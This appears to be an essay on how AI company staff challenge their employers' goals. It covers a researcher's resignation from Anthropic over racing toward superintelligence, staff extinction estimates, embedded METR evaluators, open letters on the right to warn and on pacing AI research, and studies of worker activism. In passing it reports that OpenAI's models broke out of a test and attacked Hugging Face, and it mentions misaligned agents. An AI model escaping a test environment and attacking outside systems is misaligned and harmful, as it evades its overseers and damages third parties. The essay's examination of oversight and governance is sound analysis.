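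A critic can argue that powerful AI may not be inevitable if governments or enough researchers refuse to build it, that Anthropic may have sped up the race by joining it, or that years of competition may make a careful company less careful. But each objection is also an argument that the company should not exist in its present form. A Google engineer who opposed Project Maven could still believe in the company's search engine, whereas Anthropic has no comparable business for a critic on its staff to believe in.

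The founding argument is also compatible with most warnings about AI. Evidence that a project might kill everyone would count heavily against it in other fields, but at Anthropic it can count in favour, because the more dangerous the technology is, the worse it would be for somebody reckless to develop it first. American officials reasoned in much the same way about the Soviet Union and the hydrogen bomb. An employee who predicts human extinction therefore doesn't contradict the company unless they also conclude that Anthropic should stop.

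### What the internal checks can examine

Such an employee could once have called for a halt on the grounds that Anthropic had met its own condition for one in the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

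The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that general commitment, partly because a pause by one developer might leave less careful ones in the lead. This was the company's founding argument, now applied to limits on its own work. In a later revision, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It is reasonable for a company to reserve that freedom, but an employee can't report a breach if the company chooses not to pause.

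Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. According to AIWI, staff, research partners and outside evaluators can apparently report breaches of the policy through an anonymous channel, and the executive who received the reports in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the founders. The channel covers compliance with the policy but not the decision to build AI.

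Anthropic has not published how often anyone has used its internal reporting process. In October 2024 the company disclosed some lapses, including a set of tests it finished three days late, but did not say whether an employee's report had revealed them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Anthropic described it in 2023 as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose and could remove a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority on the board. Those directors could replace the chief executive or end a research programme, so they could in principle reconsider the decision to build.

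There is no public sign that they have. Anthropic's legal purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That would put a director who thought nobody should develop it in an awkward position, but not one who thought responsible development currently meant waiting. Employees have no published right to put a case to the trustees. Any board that tried to stop the work would face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, when most of the staff were ready to leave for Microsoft.

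A stock market listing adds another difficulty. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company was still amending its registration documents for a listing in November 2026. Selling shares to the public leaves the trust in place but brings in owners with no particular attachment to it. How much this matters depends on how the votes are divided among the founders, the early investors and other shareholders. The trust's independence has never been publicly tested in a case where safety would have cost shareholders a great deal of money.

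### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of irresponsibly racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately".

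According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argues that both companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he does not accuse either of faking it. He says researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. In a post quoted in the technology blog *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he restated Anthropic's founding argument, writing that its people understand the stakes but believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

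Coxon agreed with his colleagues about the danger but rejected the conclusion they drew from it. One of his posts suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would remove the competitor whose existence justifies the race. His challenge to the research's purpose is conditional, because he objects to building systems that improve themselves before anyone knows how to control them. He later told New York City's council that AI could have tremendous benefits, and he told CBS News that today's systems are safe for people to use (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough*, 2026).

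He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Critics emphasized that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. That short tenure limits what he could know about the company's habits, but it matters less to an argument about the whole industry.

It is not publicly known whether Coxon first raised his objection inside Anthropic. He did not mention doing so in his interview with Mills. He said there that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, so by his own account he had no breach to report, but he worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asks whether it would have been better for everyone if he had worked from within.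 Perhaps it would, but the only obvious place to raise his concern was the company's general forum for suggesting safety improvements, where nobody is required to reply.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

Researchers had left with similar warnings before. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million people, by paddo's count, while Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread further because people who still worked at the companies confirmed it in the replies.

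The most senior of these at Anthropic was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, the group studying how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied within about an hour and a half that "Jacob is correct here", in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

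Anna Wang, also on Anthropic's technical staff, called this a common sentiment among her peers. Her colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of everyone surviving, and that the fear was not clever marketing. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic disciplined any of them.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and not everyone finds such estimates useful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030 as fantasy. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also credited Coxon with helping to show what people inside the two companies think. The replies from current staff are good evidence for that part of the claim, which doesn't depend on a forecast.

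They are weaker evidence that the staff want to stop. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account of the danger and kept working at Anthropic. Stanciuc says the two men reached opposite conclusions from the same reasoning, which seems right. Hubinger's post was an extraordinary admission for a company's head of alignment science, but someone who fully accepts the founding argument could have written all of it.

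Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and gave CBS a general statement about the strength of its safeguards. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal to pace AI development without halting it. The next day he said on CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", since he had accepted Coxon's diagnosis and kept building. That verdict was early, coming five days after the resignation, and Anthropic did open itself to closer outside scrutiny the following month. But paddo's description still fits on the narrower question of whether the company should keep making its models more capable.

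### Testimony and bills

*‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person before the New York City Council on 5 October, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon said he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that the companies leave most of their coding to AI and that staff have become careless about reviewing the results, which is easier to check.

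Logan Graham, representing Anthropic, told the council that the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that getting AI wrong would have real consequences for people and institutions (Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, none gave a number. Hubinger had publicly given one a month earlier. He wrote as an individual and Graham spoke for his employer, but the difference shows that an employee's candour does little to commit the company.

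One of the ten bills the council was considering would give whistleblowers a share of the fines when an AI company breaks the law. This might encourage a colleague who knew that somebody had hidden a failed test to report it, but Coxon would have earned nothing, because he had not alleged that Anthropic broke any law.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that the senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were backing a bill to let federal regulators demand safety tests and block the release of models that posed a catastrophic risk. It credited Coxon and Hubinger with bringing the senators together, but one news report written four days after the posts is weak evidence for that. Senator Bernie Sanders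 wanted to go further and ban superintelligence, though paddo points out that he was already drafting a bill before Coxon resigned. Congress had passed neither measure by the end of November.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 after Amodei publicly refused to drop two exceptions to "any lawful use" of the company's models: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic already supplied the armed forces and wanted to continue, so he was objecting to these two uses rather than to military work in general. His objection to autonomous weapons was provisional, since his stated reason was that current models were not reliable enough.

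These actions by Anthropic's leaders are on the record, but the researchers' role is much harder to establish. Curi writes that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash, but she cites no source for this and gives no details. The rest of her article draws partly on unnamed people close to the companies and the administration. It does not name a researcher who threatened to leave over the terms or describe a meeting where staff objected.

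The claim is plausible. Anthropic recruits people who worry about the misuse of AI, and they would be expensive to replace. An executive negotiating with the Pentagon would have to consider how these employees would react to a concession, even if none of them said anything. But outsiders can't verify this kind of influence, and staff could easily exercise it because they and Amodei apparently wanted much the same thing. Google's employees opposed their leaders when they asked them to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the employees lost. The Anthropic case doesn't show what would happen if the company's leaders wanted to sign and its researchers didn't want them to.

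### METR moves in

Anthropic had used METR as an outside reviewer before it let METR's staff into the company. In the spring of 2026, METR examined the section of an Anthropic risk report on models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark every conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see. After the exchange, METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and promised to publish a further review if the revisions changed METR's opinion.

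The new arrangement goes much further. In *An update on independent evaluators*, a post of 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

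An early example shows why the meaning of "narrow" matters. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. METR also criticised the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might also help other developers speed up.

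This is a respectable reason, because a safety-minded company should not publish instructions for going faster. METR was also free to tell readers how important the missing evidence was. But a commercial company would want to keep the same information from its rivals, so outsiders cannot easily tell which motive was behind a particular cut. METR's staff can, since they have seen the originals, and their willingness to complain is the main safeguard.

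METR could presumably challenge the goal itself by writing that some line of research ought to stop, since Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but its role does not call for this. A bank examiner checks whether a bank is sound and its accounts are honest, and leaves others to decide whether the country needs the bank. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic acknowledged in its amended listing documents that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work bears directly on whether the company applies such thresholds honestly. Coxon asked whether anyone should be automating this research at all, and the six assessors have no stated authority over that question.

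### Tolerance and influence

One reading is that Anthropic has a healthier culture than its competitors. Its head of alignment science told tens of millions of people that the company had no plan for its central problem, and he kept his job. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks later for reasons it has not substantiated in public, and Google DeepMind had required Sofia Liguori to stay silent for life. Anthropic compares well with both in protecting staff who speak out. Its staff also gave outsiders a public record of what they believe, which a hotline would not have produced.

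The less flattering reading is that Anthropic tolerates the criticism because it changes so little. A warning that AI might kill everyone supports the company's case for regulation and for its own caution, so Anthropic loses little by allowing it. Timnit Gebru's paper, by contrast, questioned the larger models that Google was determined to build. *Zeteo* also asked why so many employees had waited for a resignation before speaking up. Some had expressed such fears earlier, but the rush of replies suggests that others had kept quiet, which is odd in a company where disagreement is supposed to be routine.

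Anthropic also tolerates dissent partly because safety researchers are scarce. If it punished Hubinger, it might lose much of his team to a competitor. But scarcity cannot be the only reason, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers when they were also scarce.

The two readings are compatible, and the evidence fits a combination of them fairly well. Anthropic's staff seem unusually free to describe the danger, but there is no public case of this leading the company to abandon a model or a line of research. Telling the readings apart would take a dispute in which the company had a lot to lose by accepting its researchers' conclusion, for instance if Hubinger's team advised against training the next model and published its advice. Anthropic's leaders would then have to follow the advice or explain why a developer that overrules its own alignment scientists should still lead the field.

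## Open letters and collective action across AI companies

If Anthropic's alignment scientists persuaded the company to abandon its next model, a competitor could still build something similar. Some employees have therefore organised across companies. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees asked AI companies for safer ways to criticise them. Two years later, more than a thousand asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI research.

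### The right to warn

Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June, less than three weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

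1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money that people had already earned.
2. Current and former staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

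The signatories' principles would have helped someone who wanted a company to change what it was building, though the signatories did not ask for this themselves. Saunders, one of the signatories, defined a risk-related concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. Under that definition, an employee does not have to show that anyone has broken a rule.

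Companies have made the most progress on agreements that forbid criticism, though much of it came before the letter. In May 2024, OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed agreements with these clauses, but only five have publicly said that OpenAI released them from the terms. Anthropic began removing similar terms on 1 June 2024, and a co-founder said in July that the company would not enforce the old ones. Restrictive agreements at Google DeepMind and Meta were still causing disputes in 2026.

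OpenAI's anonymous hotline also predates the letter, by about two months. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published reporting policies, but neither describes the anonymous process the signatories wanted, which would reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. California's law now meets part of this demand by requiring large developers to pass anonymous reports to their directors every quarter.

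It is hard to tell whether a company has a culture of open criticism. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google got seven, and Meta and xAI got zero. Evan Hubinger issued a public warning that September and is not known to have been punished for it, which is probably better evidence about Anthropic than the score.

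No company appears to have accepted the fourth principle. It would require employers to tolerate the release of confidential information whenever an employee reasonably concluded that the company's internal process had failed. The signatories tried to make this easier to accept by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. They did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate, and a company and its critic would probably disagree.

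The letter's influence on the law is easier to trace. California's governor convened a group of experts whose report mentioned the signatories' demands, and AIWI notes that the state's AI law built on that report. The law might have protected whistleblowers anyway, since a failed earlier bill had already included such protections. Signing does not seem to have ruined anyone's career. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, joined Anthropic.

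### Pacing the Frontier

By July 2026 employees were worried specifically about AI systems that design and train their successors. OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's models broke out of a test. On 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research might improve AI faster than people could understand or control it. They pointed out that companies and countries were each under pressure not to slow down alone.

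The signatories asked the US government to back international work on tools, both technical and political, that would let people "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The statement did not list any tools, but they might include a reliable way to check that a rival laboratory had slowed its research.

The statement's website shows 1,171 signatories. The internet user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134:

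| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so its 191 signatures represent a much smaller share of its staff than Anthropic's 533. About a quarter of all signatories were anonymous. The named ones included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, but also recruiters, salespeople and a network engineer. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

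That endorsement made the statement safer to sign than the 2024 letter, but also less of a challenge. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

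Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the site that the companies must coordinate to slow the race, because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Signatories could in good conscience include both people who thought nobody should automate AI research and people who wanted to automate it next year under better supervision. This helps explain why so many people signed, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor guide to how many signatories objected to the goal.

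The statement resembles Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi's proposal on the hydrogen bomb more than the majority's call never to build one. Fermi and Rabi also wanted restraint that other countries would share. Unlike them, the AI employees asked for the means of restraint without proposing a pledge.

At least four signatories had left their companies by the end of October: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, and Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch resigned from Google DeepMind. No public information links their departures to their signatures. The four had different objections, but all signed the same two-paragraph statement.

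### What followed, and what caused it

Executives moved towards the signatories' position over the next few months. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Pressure from staff may have helped change Amodei's mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) borrowed the July statement's title and linked to it. He published four days after Coxon's resignation, when Hubinger and other colleagues had just confirmed Coxon's fears in public. But Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Although he was a chief executive, he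 had also signed the staff statement himself, so in September he was partly agreeing with his own earlier request.

The attack also affected Sam Altman, who said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that society might need AI development to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff and executives were reacting to the same event, so their views could have shifted together even if neither group had persuaded the other. By contrast, when Greg Brockman stopped his political donations, his message to staff mentioned the effect on them. Without similar evidence here, one can say only that the July statement probably made it easier for executives to speak by showing them that senior people at rival companies shared the worry.

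Competing companies may also face legal trouble if they agree to slow down. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support, so the July signatories had good reason to address Washington instead of their employers.

The government did not give them what they wanted. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). After Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

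On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president had stressed that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them. By late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that Washington was losing patience with the industry's leaders. The administration also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is the nearest thing to the international effort in the July statement, but it does not control the pace of research.

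### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei tried again with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the whole frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's.

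The waiting period would slow automated research, the subject of the July statement, without ending it. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He did not explain how an employee who already believed that could get the company to consider the question.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Dario Amodei's essay but thought it fell well short. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long safety work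 will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland expects the work to take many years.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He correctly argued that large developers can spread the cost of audits over one family of models, but businesses that customise many small models cannot. A law could avoid most of this problem by covering only the most expensive training runs, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. If lawmakers extended the rules to those models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

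On 2 December, eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had changed some of their own conduct. Anthropic had let in METR's evaluators and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic told Axios that it delayed training to improve security, so the delay does not show that staff had won an argument about whether to build the model.

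### Staff who want training to stop

The week before Amodei's second essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought companies should "stop training new models entirely". If the report is accurate, people inside both companies were making something close to a full purpose challenge.

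Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. So many sources make it likely that the debates were real, but some of these sources worked outside the companies. Mills did not say how many people wanted training to stop, how senior they were or whether they had told their managers. It is also unclear whether they wanted training to stop permanently or only until somebody solved the control problem. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the report describes the demand as a pause "for now", which is a much weaker position.

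OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic's point is a sensible reply to people who would train the models but keep them for the companies' own use. It also supports the staff who want training to stop, since a company that automates its research can create the danger without releasing anything.

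### Studies of how often staff succeed

A reader could conclude from the public cases that AI workers often win or that they hardly ever do, depending on which cases the reader remembers. Researchers have tried to study worker activism more systematically, but they have mostly asked questions other than how often workers win.

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reviewed about six years of campaigns aimed at employers, other researchers and governments. Belfield found some notable successes, including the Google protest over Project Maven, and attributed them to a shared culture and the scarcity of skilled people. The paper cannot show how often staff objections succeed, because it covers only known campaigns.

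*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, examines about a decade of collective action. It covers harms that a system may cause even when it works as intended, so its subject is close to challenges to the purpose of research. It divides the handling of a harm into three stages: someone identifies the harm, someone decides what to do, and the organisation responds. It also sorts the reasons workers gave for having a say: the system affected them, they should control the product of their labour, or they knew the system well. The chapter explains how workers claim authority but does not calculate how often they get what they ask for.

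Both researchers have also worked on the Collective Action in Tech archive, a public collection of petitions, protests, strikes and other actions across the technology industry. The archive classifies events by categories such as form of action, kind of worker and issue, so it is useful for tracking what workers protest about. Calculating a success rate would require following each case to determine whether the employer changed a goal, changed its conduct or only promised to listen. There appears to be no newer count of this kind for AI research.

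In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people, across five continents and many kinds of organisation. The ethical concerns the engineers described ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. The researchers found that even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because their jobs were insecure or their employers had reasons to carry on. The participants were not a random sample, and many did not work on AI, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

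Counts of successes also miss objections that never become public. An engineer may persuade a manager to drop a project, and neither will tell a journalist. Suppose staff raise 100 objections in a year. Ten reach the press, and four of those succeed. If nine of the 90 private objections also succeed, the true success rate is 13 per cent. If 60 of them do, it is 64 per cent. A count based on press reports would show 40 per cent in both cases. Private failures go unreported too, so the published cases don't necessarily make staff look weaker than they are.

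An internal survey would also miss people who never take the job because they reject the goal, though they may still have some influence. Amodei writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. If he is right, some of the most effective pressure comes from people who never appear in a count of employee protests. But he has an obvious interest in believing this, and his example is about how companies build AI rather than whether they should. Someone who declines all of their offers sends a much less useful signal, because no company can win that person over by adopting a better practice.

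Public cases are also unusual, since they tend to involve famous companies, large numbers of signatures or somebody prepared to risk a career. Google could cancel its Maven contract without giving up a main line of business, so that success is poor evidence of what would happen if a few researchers at a less wealthy company asked it to abandon its only product.

### Should AI company staff steer policy?

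Successful collective action would raise a different problem, because it could let AI researchers decide what a company builds or which laws it supports. Teachers and nurses do not have that power. AI researchers are unelected, many are very well paid, and they work for a handful of companies. Many also own shares in their employer, so they may gain from rules that slow the whole field while their company is ahead.

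Critics have made a similar complaint about the executives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both objections would still apply if the proposals came from a few hundred of the companies' researchers instead of their chief executives.

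The usual reply is that unelected people are already deciding. If staff keep quiet, the choice falls to executives and investors, who have larger financial interests and often less direct knowledge of the models. The 2024 signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The July 2026 signatories asked an elected government to act, which is a fairly democratic thing for a powerful group to do.

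The reasons Nedzhvetskaya and Tan identified support different kinds of power that staff might claim. Knowing a system well is a good reason for the public to hear from staff and for companies to answer them. Having a say over one's own labour supports a right to refuse the work. Neither justifies letting staff decide for everyone else. Being affected by the technology is a reason to have a vote on it, but that reason also applies to billions of people who do not work for an AI company.

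On this view, an open letter that gives its reasons is easier to defend than a private threat to resign unless the company changes its position on a bill. Staff may still make the threat, since they are free to resign, but voters cannot examine the argument behind it. Companies could reduce the need for such threats by answering objections properly. Governments could do the same by making rules that do not depend on which researchers are hardest to replace.

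The staff may not keep this power for long. Belfield thought it depended on talent being scarce, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models were already writing most of the code added to its own software, according to Nolan. If AI takes over much of the research as well, companies will have less to fear from a resignation. Researchers who object to automating their field therefore have a practical reason to raise their objections now, while their employers still need them.
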